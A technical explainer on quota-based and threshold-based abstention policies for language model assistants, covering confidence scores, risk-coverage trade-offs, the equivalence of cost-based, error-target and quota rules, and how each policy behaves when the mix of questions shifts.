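# Quota-based and threshold-based abstention policies for language model assistants

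## What are quota and threshold abstention policies?

An abstention policy is a rule for deciding which questions a language model assistant answers. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude write fluently even when they are wrong, so a developer who wants fewer wrong answers to reach users can have the assistant withhold some. Under a quota policy, the developer decides in advance what share of questions the assistant will answer, say 80%, and the assistant gives the answers it is most confident in, up to that share. Under a threshold policy, the developer sets a minimum confidence level, and the assistant gives every answer that meets it, so the share of questions answered can vary.

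Researchers study such rules under the name selective prediction. The idea is much older than language models, and *SelectiveNet* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2019) traces it to work by Chow in 1957.

Abstention means withholding an answer and either telling the user so or passing the question to a person. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao et al., 2024), a survey of the field, lists three reasons to abstain: the question has no good answer as worded, the model has too little confidence in its answer, or answering would conflict with human values such as safety or privacy. Quota and threshold policies deal with confidence. An assistant also abstains when it declines to explain how to build a weapon, but a score for how likely its answer is to be correct doesn't help with that decision.

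Some replies are hard to classify as either abstentions or answers. A model may decline and then guess anyway, which Wen and colleagues class as partial abstention. The benchmark *AbstentionBench* (2025) uses a second language model to classify each reply. Saying "I don't know" or pointing out a fault in the question counts as an abstention, but a direct reply without enough caveats does not. A developer who enforces the policy outside the model avoids this difficulty, because the software either releases a proposed answer or withholds it.

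Without an explicit policy, the rate of abstention depends heavily on the model. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave eight current models 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, each with an option to abstain. When the correct answer was among the options, ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained and ChatGPT Astra abstained 63.0% of the time. When the researchers replaced the correct answer with a false one, so that abstaining became the right response, abstention rose by only 5.05 percentage points on average. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) estimated the accuracy at which a model hands over half of its cases, which acts like a cutoff that nobody chose. The estimate was 56% for one model in the Qwen3.5 family and 81% for a larger one.

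### Confidence scores

Both policies need a confidence score, a number assigned to each proposed answer that is meant to be higher when the answer is more likely to be right. These scores commonly come from four sources.

Token probability is the confidence measure that takes the least computing. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. *A Calibrated Reflection Approach for Enhancing Confidence Estimation in LLMs* (2026) describes the usual method, which averages the logarithms of these probabilities over the whole answer. Measuring agreement between samples takes more computing because the developer puts the same question to the model several times and counts how often the answers match. A developer can also ask the model to state its confidence. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence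 in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) compares stated percentages such as "73%" with verbal hedges, alongside token probability and agreement. The remaining source is a trained error predictor, often called a probe. It is a small classifier that takes in the model's internal activations, the numbers its layers compute while producing an answer, and is trained on labelled examples to recognise patterns that accompany mistakes.

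Not everyone can use all of these. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) tested 27 ways of estimating confidence in medical consultations. Eleven use only the model's text, and the other 16 need access to its internal states, which in practice limited them to open-source models. A method that works on one model also may not work on another. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026), stated confidence was the best or second-best method across datasets for one open model, gpt-oss-20b. For another, Qwen3-8B, it did not consistently beat a random baseline. A developer therefore has to test the score on the model that will use it.

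### Coverage and selective risk

Two quantities describe what a policy does. Coverage is the share of questions the assistant answers, and selective risk is the share of the answers given that are wrong. If the assistant gives C correct answers and E wrong ones to N questions, then, in the notation of *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026):

coverage = (C + E) / N  
selective risk = E / (C + E)

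An assistant that answers nothing has zero coverage and no defined selective risk. A low error rate therefore means little unless we also know how many questions the assistant answered.

In this example, an assistant has proposed answers to ten questions, with confidences 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.92, 0.88, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45 and 0.30. If these scores are calibrated, so that answers scored 0.80, for example, are right 80% of the time, each answer adds one minus its confidence to the expected number of errors. The table shows what happens as the assistant works down the list.

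| Answers given | Lowest confidence among them | Coverage | Expected errors | Expected selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 10% | 0.02 | 2.0% |
| 2 | 0.97 | 20% | 0.05 | 2.5% |
| 3 | 0.95 | 30% | 0.10 | 3.3% |
| 4 | 0.92 | 40% | 0.18 | 4.5% |
| 5 | 0.88 | 50% | 0.30 | 6.0% |
| 6 | 0.80 | 60% | 0.50 | 8.3% |
| 7 | 0.70 | 70% | 0.80 | 11.4% |
| 8 | 0.60 | 80% | 1.20 | 15.0% |
| 9 | 0.45 | 90% | 1.75 | 19.4% |
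| 10 | 0.30 | 100% | 2.45 | 24.5% |

Plotting the last column against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) draws it by varying the confidence cutoff over its whole range, and notes that the area under the curve is a popular summary of performance, with a smaller area being better. The curve here rises at every step, but real curves can dip because models make some mistakes with high confidence.

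### How each policy picks its answers

A policy is a way of choosing a point on this curve. Geifman and El-Yaniv observe that one can define the best selective model as either the one with the lowest risk at a given coverage or the one with the highest coverage at a given risk. A quota sets the coverage. With a quota of 80%, the assistant in the example answers eight questions, and the developer accepts the 15% expected error on those answers.

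The simplest way to run a quota is to wait until a batch of questions is complete and then rank the answers by score. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, formalise this for a deployer who can review a fixed number of answers. The deployer reviews the lowest-scoring answers and breaks ties at the cutoff at random. This meets the quota exactly, apart from rounding.

A live assistant usually cannot wait for the batch, because each user expects an immediate reply. Geifman and El-Yaniv solve this by estimating a cutoff from past traffic. For coverage c, the developer collects scores on a sample of earlier questions and sets the cutoff at the 100(1 − c) percentile, which is the 20th percentile for an 80% quota. The sample does not need labels for which answers were right, because the cutoff depends only on the scores. If the ten questions above were the past sample, any cutoff above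 0.45 and up to 0.60 would work.

A quota run this way works like a threshold when the assistant decides whether to answer. The two policies differ in what the developer tries to hold steady, and therefore in what leads the developer to change the cutoff. Coverage also becomes approximate, and it can fall far from the target if the sample is poorly chosen. When Geifman and El-Yaniv set a cutoff for 75% coverage using the images they had trained an image classifier on, the classifier answered only 64.16% of new images.

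Threshold policies come in two kinds. In one, the developer sets a fixed confidence cutoff directly. A cutoff of 0.75 lets through six of the ten answers, with an expected error of 8.3%. The expected error is well below 25% because the cutoff limits the risk of the weakest answer the assistant may give, and most of the answers it gives are much safer.

The cutoff can be based on how much harm a wrong answer does. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* scores a correct answer at 1 − τ, an error at −τ and an abstention at zero, where τ is the cutoff. An answer with probability p of being right has an average score of (1 − τ)p − τ(1 − p), or p − τ, so answering scores better on average than abstaining when p is above τ. A cutoff of 0.75 therefore suits a setting where a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right one does good.

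An error-target threshold is based on selective risk, the error rate among the answers given. The developer sets a tolerable rate, say 10%, and looks for the cutoff that releases as many answers as possible while keeping selective risk below that rate. In the example, that again means six answers, since a seventh would raise the expected error rate to 11.4%. A developer who tried to meet the same target by requiring 90% confidence in every answer would release only four, with an expected error rate of 4.5%.

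Finding an error-target threshold requires a calibration sample of past questions with answers already labelled right or wrong. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, describe a standard procedure. For each candidate cutoff, they count the errors among the past answers it would have released, then compute an upper bound on the true error rate because the sample may have few errors by chance. They keep the most permissive cutoff whose bound stays within the target. If no cutoff qualifies, the assistant must abstain on every question. *READY or Not* (2026) uses a simpler safeguard for workplace agents that either finish a case or send it to a reviewer. It requires the cutoff to beat the reliability target by five percentage points on past cases, because a cutoff tuned to hit the target exactly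 tends to miss it on new ones.

### Calibration and ranking quality

A fixed cutoff treats the confidence score as a probability, so it depends on calibration. A quota uses only the order of the scores, so it depends on ranking quality, or how well the score places right answers above wrong ones. Gulati and Wunder point out that any transformation that preserves this order leaves a quota's selected set unchanged.

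Suppose the assistant in the example becomes overconfident and reports the square root of each true probability, so 0.60 becomes 0.77 and 0.30 becomes 0.55. The 80% quota still selects the same eight answers. The fixed cutoff of 0.75 now lets through eight answers instead of six, and the expected error rises from 8.3% to 15% even though the policy hasn't changed. A developer who used labelled answers to reset the error-target threshold would move it to between 0.84 and 0.89 and recover the original six. An error target can therefore cope with a miscalibrated score, but it requires collecting labels.

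In practice, two scores can rank answers about equally well but differ in how closely they match actual accuracy. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) compared a probe with the stated confidence of a model trained to forecast news events. The probe had an AUROC of 0.756 and stated confidence had 0.758. AUROC is the chance that a randomly drawn correct answer scores higher than a randomly drawn wrong one, so 0.5 is a coin flip and 1 is perfect. Yet the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.044 for the probe and 0.093 for stated confidence, and forecasts stated at 0.93 came true only 70% of the time. A quota would work about equally well overall with either score, but anyone who set a fixed cutoff of 0.9 on stated confidence would be badly misled about the accuracy of the forecasts that passed it.

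Conversely, if an assistant is right on 75.5% of questions, as in the example, a score of 0.755 on every question is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which ones to answer.

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, measure how much accuracy a model loses through poor ordering by comparing it with an ideal ranking that puts every correct answer ahead of every wrong one. If the model's overall accuracy is a, the ideal ranking produces no errors until coverage reaches a, and beyond that its accuracy is a divided by coverage. Over a long run of questions like the ten above, the ideal error rate at 80% coverage would be 5.6%, compared with 15% in the table. Part of such a gap can't be removed, because some questions are unpredictable whatever the evidence. Closing the rest requires a better score. Rabanser and Papernot found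 that recalibration that only stretches or squeezes the scores does little to close the gap, because it rarely changes their order.

A model can also attempt the right share of questions without ranking them well. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to decide, before answering a mathematics question, whether to solve it or delegate it to a stronger system. One version chose to solve 82.4% of the questions, very close to the 81.8% it could solve, but only 79.0% of its decisions were right, compared with 87.8% for a version trained by reinforcement learning.

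Even AUROC can hide differences that matter under a quota, because it measures the whole ranking and a quota cuts the ranking at one point. In one of Gulati and Wunder's experiments, on grade-school mathematics problems, AUROC did not distinguish a probe from the model's own judgment of its answers. But when only 5% of the answers could be reviewed, the probe caught 9.3 percentage points more of the errors than the model's judgment did. A developer choosing a score for a quota should compare candidates at the coverage the quota will use.

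### What oversight needs from a policy

An abstention policy also helps the people responsible for an assistant oversee it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework from a research seminar on human oversight, calls oversight effective when it "reduces occurrence and severity of harms". For an assistant that may abstain, this requires a policy that limits errors, overseers who notice when performance falls, reviewers who can handle the workload, and a way for outsiders to check that the rule is in force.

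An error is contained if the policy or a reviewer stops the wrong answer before a user relies on it. Of the 2.45 errors expected in the example, the 80% quota lets 1.20 through and the 0.75 cutoff lets 0.50 through. The cutoff is stricter, but about two of the four answers it withholds would have been right.

Detecting a decline in an assistant's performance requires a measure that changes when the assistant gets worse, and the two policies allow different measures to change. *Keeping an Eye on AI* describes monitoring as observing a system against benchmarks such as performance thresholds set beforehand. The EU's AI Act, as quoted on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, similarly requires that people overseeing high-risk systems be able to detect "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". They must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily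 on a system's output.

The workload depends on review capacity, the number of cases people can check in a given period. Systems with similar accuracy can need very different amounts of review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target of 76%, one needed human review of 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%. A quota fixes the share of cases that go to reviewers, which makes staffing easier to plan, but the number of cases to review still doubles if traffic doubles.

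Gulati and Wunder imagine an outside auditor who fixes a review budget, tests the confidence score on labelled answers and measures the errors that remain among the released answers. The auditor can verify a quota from a log of which questions the assistant answered. Verifying a fixed cutoff also requires the confidence scores, which the developer may not disclose. Verifying an error target requires someone to establish which released answers were wrong.

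## When do a quota and a threshold choose the same questions?

A quota and a threshold choose the same questions when they cut the same ranking at the same place. In the ten-question example, the assistant answers the top six questions under either a 60% quota or a confidence threshold of 0.75. Every quota has a matching threshold as long as the mix of questions stays the same. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023) proved in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* that no policy does better than ranking the questions by risk and cutting the ranking once, whether a developer starts from a penalty for abstaining, a limit on errors or a quota.

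### Three definitions of the best policy

The theory began with machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, asked how such a machine should handle deteriorated print if it could reject a character instead of guessing. Chow considered two goals, minimising the expected loss, using weights set beforehand for the consequences of each decision, and minimising the error rate for a given rejection rate, which is what a quota does.

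Stating these goals exactly takes a little notation. Let r(x) be the chance that the assistant's proposed answer to question x is wrong, and let a(x) be the probability that the assistant gives that answer. Usually a(x) is 0 or 1, but values in between will matter when questions tie. If E[ ] means the average over all the questions the assistant receives, then:

coverage = E[a(x)]  
selective risk = E[r(x) a(x)] / E[a(x)]

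In the cost-based model, a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing, and an abstention costs a fixed amount ε. The best policy has the lowest average cost:

minimise E[r(x) a(x) + ε(1 − a(x))]

The developer can solve this one question at a time. Answering has an expected loss of r(x) and abstaining has a loss of ε, so the assistant should answer when r(x) is below ε, which means when its confidence is above 1 − ε. If the loss from an abstention is a fifth of the loss from an error, the cutoff is 0.8. This is Chow's rule, and it only requires the assistant to know which side of the cutoff the true probability is on. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with a cutoff of 0.8, it makes no difference whether that probability is above 0.88 or above 0.96.

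Many developers can't put a figure on ε. Pietraszek (2004), in *Optimizing Abstaining Classifiers using ROC Analysis*, noticed in simulations that the assumed cost of abstaining had a large effect on how many cases the classifier left undecided, and proposed two models that do without it. In the bounded-improvement model, the developer sets a limit λ on selective risk and asks for as many answers as possible:

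maximise coverage, subject to selective risk ≤ λ

Pietraszek gives the example of a medical test that has to reach a chosen misclassification cost while leaving as few cases undecided as possible. An error-target threshold solves the same problem.

In the bounded-abstention model, the developer limits the share of abstentions, which amounts to setting a minimum coverage ω:

minimise selective risk, subject to coverage ≥ ω

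This is a quota. Pietraszek had in mind a system that passes undecided cases to a human expert with limited time. If 100 cases arrive each hour and the expert can handle 20, the system can abstain on at most 20% of them, so ω is 80%.

Researchers still use both models. Salem and colleagues treat the first as the central problem in setting a cutoff, and *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) describes the second as the conventional goal.

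### Why a single cut is enough

Franc and colleagues proved that a policy of the following form solves all three problems:

a(x) = 1 if r(x) < α  
a(x) = ν if r(x) = α  
a(x) = 0 if r(x) > α

α is a cutoff on risk, and ν is the probability of answering a question whose risk equals α. The three models differ only in how they determine these two numbers. The proof also works for an imperfect model, because the proposed answers can be treated as fixed, leaving only the choice of which to release.

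The proof for a quota works by swapping questions. Suppose a policy answers one question while withholding a safer one. Swapping them leaves coverage unchanged and lowers the expected number of errors, so the original policy was not the best. In the ten-question example, an assistant with an 80% quota might answer the question at confidence 0.45 and withhold the one at 0.70, for an expected error rate of 18.1%. Swapping the two lowers the rate to 15.0%, and no further swap helps. A policy that no swap can improve must make a single cut, answering every question below some level of risk and none above it. The formal proof by Franc and colleagues swaps equal shares of the traffic instead of single questions.

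The same swap argument works for an error target. The swap lowers the error rate without reducing coverage, which leaves room under the limit to answer another question. A policy that still allows such a swap therefore wasn't answering as many questions as it could. The cost-based model doesn't need this argument, because the developer compares each question with ε separately.

The theorem implies that if the score ranks questions correctly, the risk-coverage curve shows the lowest risk any policy could reach at each quota. The area under the curve is the average risk from picking a quota at random, which is about 9.7% for the ten questions.

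#### Ties

A quota policy chooses at random when its cutoff falls among questions with the same risk. Suppose the assistant receives a long run of questions like the ten in the example, so that each confidence level accounts for 10% of the traffic. The cutoff for a 75% quota then falls in the middle of the questions at 0.60. The assistant answers all the questions with higher confidence and a random half of those at 0.60, for an expected error rate of 13.3%.

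An error target can also fall between the error rates of two adjacent cutoffs. With a target of 10%, the assistant can answer everything at 0.80 and above with an error rate of 8.3%, but adding the questions at 0.70 would raise the rate to 11.4%. If it answers half of the questions at 0.70, coverage is 65% and the expected error rate is exactly 10%. Under the cost-based model, questions at the cutoff have the same cost whether the assistant answers or abstains, so it can treat them all alike.

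A developer can choose among tied questions at random or in order of arrival, because the conditions that Franc and colleagues derive fix only the share of tied questions that the assistant answers. If the scores vary continuously, ties almost never occur.

Ties that exist only in the score are more harmful, and they are common when a model states its confidence in round numbers. Suppose the score gives the same value to the questions at 0.70 and 0.60. With a 70% quota, the assistant would answer a random half of each group, and its error rate would be 12.1% instead of 11.4%. This score is not "proper" in Franc and colleagues' sense, because a proper score always ranks lower-risk questions ahead of higher-risk ones.

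### From the harm of an error to a cutoff

The cost ε can be hard to think about, because it compares an abstention with an error. Developers of language models more often start from the harm of a wrong answer. Let a right answer earn 1 point, a wrong answer lose L points and an abstention earn nothing. If the answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − L(1 − p)

The assistant should answer when this is above zero, which means that p(1 + L) is greater than L, or

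p > L / (1 + L)

A penalty of 3 gives a cutoff of 0.75, and a penalty of 9 gives 0.90. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), which tests systems that look up documents before answering, uses a penalty of 4, which gives a cutoff of 0.8. The formula is Chow's rule on a different scale, with ε = 1/(1 + L).

A developer can create the same incentive by rewarding abstention instead of penalising errors. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, show that a penalty of 3 is strategically equivalent to giving 75% credit for an abstention and none for a wrong answer. They want benchmarks to state such rules in the question itself, so that a model can adjust to them. Most popular benchmarks give no credit for abstaining and don't penalise errors. The penalty and the cutoff are then both zero, so a model scores best by answering everything.

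Anyone reusing these instructions should check that the penalty matches the cutoff. An earlier preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), gives the correct formula for the penalty, t/(1 − t) for a cutoff t, but prints a penalty of 2 for a cutoff of 0.75. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) corrects it to 3 when it reuses the prompt. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a cutoff of about 0.67. With that penalty, an answer with a 70% chance of being right would earn 0.1 points on average, so a model that followed the instruction to answer only above 0.75 would lose points by abstaining.

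A penalty also sets only one point on the risk-coverage curve. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) notes this about methods that train a model to abstain by penalising its errors. One such method, TruthRL, uses a penalty of 1, which gives a cutoff of 0.5. Another, Reinforced Hesitation, trains a separate model for each penalty.

The formula gives the right cutoff for a given p, but the incentive doesn't ensure that a model knows its own p, as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* notes. A model that knew its p would never have a negative expected score, because it would abstain whenever answering would lose points on average. Kalai and colleagues gave 4,326 factual questions to four leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and stated the scoring rule each time. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so they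 would have done better to abstain on every question.

### Converting one setting into another

The three models share a solution, so a developer can convert a setting in one into a setting in another. The table shows these conversions for the ten-question example, assuming the assistant answers either all or none of the questions at each confidence level.

| Coverage | Confidence cutoff | Penalty L for a wrong answer | Error target |
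|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | above 0.80, up to 0.88 | 4.0 to 7.3 | 6.0% to 8.3% |
| 60% | above 0.70, up to 0.80 | 2.3 to 4.0 | 8.3% to 11.4% |
| 70% | above 0.60, up to 0.70 | 1.5 to 2.3 | 11.4% to 15.0% |
| 80% | above 0.45, up to 0.60 | 0.8 to 1.5 | 15.0% to 19.4% |
| 90% | above 0.30, up to 0.45 | 0.4 to 0.8 | 19.4% to 24.5% |

The table shows that a quota implies a view about harm, even if the developer never states one. An 80% quota suits these questions only if a wrong answer does between 0.8 and 1.5 times as much harm as a right answer does good. A developer who thinks this ratio is three should set a 60% quota instead. Developers who chose a quota for convenience or to suit a staffing plan can check it by looking up the penalty it implies.

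*Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (Shekhar, Ghavamzadeh and Javidi, 2019) derives this correspondence for problems with two possible answers and uses it to build a classifier that meets a quota. Methods already existed for training a classifier with a known penalty for abstaining, so Shekhar and colleagues search for the penalty that produces the desired abstention rate. They train with a penalty in the middle of the possible range, halve the range, and repeat.

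The developer can calculate a cutoff from L alone, before seeing any questions, but needs a calibration sample to convert that cutoff into a quota or an error target.

### Average risk and marginal risk

An error target limits the average risk of the answers given, while a cost-based cutoff limits the marginal risk, which is the risk of the weakest answer allowed.

With an error target of 15%, the assistant answers eight of the ten questions in the example. The eighth answer has a confidence of 0.60, so it has a 40% chance of being wrong. With a cutoff of 0.75, the assistant would withhold that answer and the seventh, which has a confidence of 0.70.

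The assistant can give such a risky answer because its safer answers contain fewer expected errors than the target allows. At a rate of 15%, the five most confident answers could contain 0.75 expected errors, but they contain only 0.30, which leaves 0.45. The next three answers contain 0.90 expected errors, 0.45 more than their own share, so the eight answers together exactly meet the target. Franc and colleagues write the risk cutoff as λ + b, where λ is the error target and b is never negative. Here λ is 0.15 and b is 0.25. An assistant that receives more easy questions can give riskier answers and still meet its target.

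This matters to a developer who thinks a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right one does good. The expected score falls from 4.0 points with six answers to 3.2 with eight, because the seventh answer loses 0.2 points on average and the eighth loses 0.6. A 15% target therefore makes the assistant give two answers that the developer would prefer to withhold.

A user who asks the eighth question and knows only that the assistant is wrong 15% of the time will trust the answer far too much. A published average error rate describes the service as a whole, so it is more useful for a promise to a regulator than for a person deciding whether to rely on one answer.

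Average risk can be calculated from marginal risk. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, showed that an optimal system's error rate can be derived from how its rejection rate changes with the cutoff. When the cutoff in the example drops from 0.70 to 0.60, the assistant answers 10 more questions in every 100 and makes 4 more errors. Adding up the errors from all such steps gives the total without labeling any answers. However, the total is only as accurate as the probabilities, and an overconfident score will make it too low.

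### What the equivalence assumes

The theorem assumes that the developer knows the distribution of questions and the true risk of each answer. It concerns averages over that distribution, so it applies better to a long run of questions than to a short one. Suppose the assistant answers the top eight questions, its scores are perfectly calibrated, and its errors are independent. There is still about a one in three chance that at least two answers will be wrong, which would make the actual error rate 25% or more. Chance has much less effect on the error rate of an assistant that handles thousands of questions a day.

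The ranking also has to reflect both the probability of an error and the harm it would do. Kalai and colleagues observe that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than getting an elevator's capacity limit wrong. If the elevator error does ten times as much harm, an elevator answer with a 5% chance of being wrong carries more risk than an acronym answer with a 30% chance. Franc and colleagues account for this by defining r(x) as expected loss, but a score that measures only the probability of being right will put the two answers in the wrong order.

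The cost of abstaining, however, has to be the same for every question. Pietraszek's cost-based model lets this cost depend on the true class of the case, and a missing answer can matter more to some users than to others. When the cost varies, the best cost-based policy compares each question's risk with its own cost of abstaining, so a quota that counts every abstention equally can choose different questions.

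Real confidence scores never rank answers perfectly, which makes both policies worse but doesn't make them disagree. If a quota and a threshold use the same flawed score on the same traffic, each quota still has a matching cutoff, and the two policies make the same mistakes. Franc and colleagues mention earlier attempts to improve on a single cutoff by tuning a separate one for each class, which can help when the score is less reliable for some kinds of question than for others.

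The assumption that most often fails in deployment is that questions keep coming from one known distribution. When it fails, the two policies choose different questions. Pietraszek similarly warned that a classifier that is optimal on the cases used to build it may not be optimal on others, unless those original cases are representative. For example, a developer can match a 60% quota to a cutoff of 0.75 on last month's questions. If this month's questions are harder and their scores are lower, the assistant has to answer some questions below 0.75 to meet the quota, while under the fixed cutoff it answers fewer than 60%.

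## What happens to each policy when the questions change?

When the questions change, coverage can change under a fixed cutoff, and selective risk can change under a fixed quota. Suppose an assistant receives 100 questions. It answers 80 easy ones with a confidence of 0.9 and gets 90% right, and it answers 20 hard ones with a confidence of 0.5 and gets half right. A cutoff of 0.7 and an 80% quota both release the 80 easy answers, of which 8 are wrong.

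The table keeps those two settings and changes the questions or the scores. Case A has 40 easy questions and 60 hard ones. Case B uses the original mix, but the assistant is overconfident and scores its answers to hard questions at 0.9. In case C, it scores them at 0.95, higher than its answers to easy questions. The assistant gets 90% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones right throughout.

| Case | Policy | Answers given | Expected errors | Selective risk | Answers withheld | Errors among them |
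|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Either | 80 | 8 | 10% | 20 | 10 |
| A: harder mix | 0.7 cutoff | 40 | 4 | 10% | 60 | 30 |
| A: harder mix | 80% quota | 80 | 24 | 30% | 20 | 10 |
| B: overconfidence | 0.7 cutoff | 100 | 18 | 18% | 0 | 0 |
| B: overconfidence | 80% quota | 80 | 14.4 | 18% | 20 | 3.6 |
| C: broken ranking | 0.7 cutoff | 100 | 18 | 18% | 0 | 0 |
| C: broken ranking | 80% quota | 80 | 16 | 20% | 20 | 2 |

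Researchers usually classify distribution shifts by what changes in the inputs. *Know When to Abstain* (Heng and Soh, 2025) distinguishes covariate shift, where the inputs look different but the possible answers stay the same, from semantic shift, which typically introduces new classes of answer. For example, paintings of cats are a covariate shift for a classifier trained on photographs of cats. An abstention policy uses only the confidence scores, so the effect on those scores matters more than the type of input.

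### A harder mix of questions

In case A, the scores are still accurate, so the cutoff keeps the error rate at 10%, as the developer wanted. However, the assistant now withholds 60 answers instead of 20.

To meet the quota, the assistant has to answer 40 of the hard questions. Each extra hard question takes the place of an easy one among the answers given, and a hard answer is 40 percentage points more likely to be wrong. If h of the 100 questions are hard, and h is at least 20, then:

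expected errors = 8 + 0.4(h − 20)

Selective risk therefore rises by half a percentage point for each extra hard question, and reaches 50% when every question is hard.

A better confidence score would help only up to a point. Overall accuracy in case A is 66%, so an 80% quota would still have an error rate of 17.5% even with the ideal ranking described earlier.

Whether the extra answers are worth giving depends on the harm from errors. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 3, the cutoff scores 24 points in case A and the quota scores −16, which is worse than answering nothing. If a wrong answer loses only half a point, the quota scores 44 and the cutoff scores 34.

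The quota also wastes good answers when the questions get easier. If all 100 questions are easy, an assistant using the cutoff answers all of them and makes 10 errors. With the quota, it withholds 20 answers, 18 of which would have been right.

When the harder questions first arrive, a live quota behaves like a threshold policy. The developer set its cutoff from past traffic, so the assistant answers only 40 of every 100 questions. The error rate rises only later, when the developer sees that coverage has fallen and lowers the cutoff to bring it back to 80%.

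A fixed cutoff doesn't always hold the error rate as steady as it does in case A, where all the answers above the cutoff are equally reliable. If scores are calibrated, a cutoff of τ keeps the expected error rate at or below 1 − τ for any mix of questions, but the rate can vary below that limit. In the earlier ten-question example, a cutoff of 0.75 gave an expected error rate of 8.3%. If every answer that passed had a confidence of 0.80, the expected error rate would be 20%.

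The error rate can rise further under an error-target threshold. With a 15% target, the cutoff in that example was 0.60, so the error rate could rise to 40% if most answers scored near the cutoff.

*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) shows coverage falling in this way. The researchers tested small open models on tasks with a fixed list of options, such as choosing the topic of a news story. They trained an error predictor on features such as the probability of the top option and its lead over the next one, set a cutoff meant to keep selective risk below 10%, and applied it to nine changed sets of questions. A fine-tuned version of Qwen3-4B answered 89.1% of familiar questions but only 55.8% of the changed ones. Its average error rate on the changed questions was 4.8%, and it exceeded the 10% target in 3 of 27 tests.

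In one of the changed sets, the model had to sort bank customers' messages into 77 categories. Its accuracy fell from 91.4% on familiar questions to 56.3%, and it withheld every answer. Under an 80% quota, at least 29.6% of the answers given would have been wrong, even with an ideal ranking. The real figure would probably have been higher, because unfamiliar tasks can make the ranking worse. When a smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, sorted bank messages and financial tweets, even the most confident 5% of its answers were wrong 30% to 60% of the time.

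### Overconfidence

In case B, every question passes the cutoff, so the assistant answers all 100 and the error rate rises from 10% to 18%. The error rate under the quota is also 18%, because the scores no longer separate easy questions from hard ones and the assistant has to choose among them at random. But the quota still withholds 20 answers, which would have included an expected 3.6 errors.

If a model becomes overconfident but still ranks its answers in the same order, as in the earlier square-root example, it can answer more questions under a fixed cutoff but not under a quota. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* shows how this can happen when a developer sets the cutoff using questions unlike those the model later faces. In the experiment, 12 versions of small open models judged whether their own answers were correct, and the researcher used labelled questions from TriviaQA, a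 trivia dataset, to convert these judgments into probabilities. With a cutoff of 0.75, the models answered 29% of questions from another dataset, PopQA, which ranges from popular subjects to obscure ones. The reported scores imply that only about 52% of those answers were right, and abstaining on every question would have scored better.

When the researcher reversed the datasets and calibrated on PopQA, the scores were too low for TriviaQA. Neither conversion changed the order of the judgments, so a quota would have led to the same abstentions, apart from ties.

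A cutoff that is too strict can also be worse than none. *No Fixed Configuration Is Best* (2026) tested language models on matching columns between databases, where many columns have no match and the model should abstain on them. The best cutoff was 0.45 for a medical database and 0.65 for a company's internal records. The results use F1, a score out of 100 that penalises both wrong and missed matches. On the medical database, the 0.65 cutoff scored 49.2, compared with 53.2 for never abstaining and 67.9 for the best cutoff. On the company records, the 0.45 cutoff scored 81.0, compared with 51.7 for never abstaining and 93.4 for the best cutoff.

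Some cutoffs transfer well to new questions. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) studied a method that makes uncertain details in long answers less specific. Cutoffs chosen on one benchmark, LongFact, kept error rates broadly in line with their targets on another, FactScore, especially when the targets were low. Both benchmarks test the factual accuracy of long answers, so the change may have been milder than a move from trivia to obscure subjects.

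The size of the fall in accuracy doesn't show whether a cutoff will fail. In Saeed and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-4B was right on 71.3% of questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and on 56.3% of the bank messages. Yet the cutoff worked better on the bank messages, because the model's confidence fell along with its accuracy and it abstained. On MMLU, the model was confident in many of its wrong answers. It answered 66.5% of the questions in a simulated stream and got 16.0% of those wrong, well above the 10% target.

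The choice of score matters too. With Qwen3-0.6B, a cutoff on the probability of the top option missed the 10% target in 15 of 27 tests, while a cutoff on the trained error predictor missed it in 5. Saeed and colleagues suggest that a single cutoff on probability transfers poorly between tasks with different numbers of options. The error predictor takes the number of options into account.

### Broken ranking

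Case C is worse for the quota. The hard questions now have the highest scores, so the assistant answers all 20 of them and fills the remaining 60 places with easy ones. It makes 16 errors, compared with the 14.4 expected if it had chosen 80 questions at random. Reviewers receive only easy questions and find 2 errors in 20 answers. The cutoff gives the same result as in case B, because every answer passes it.

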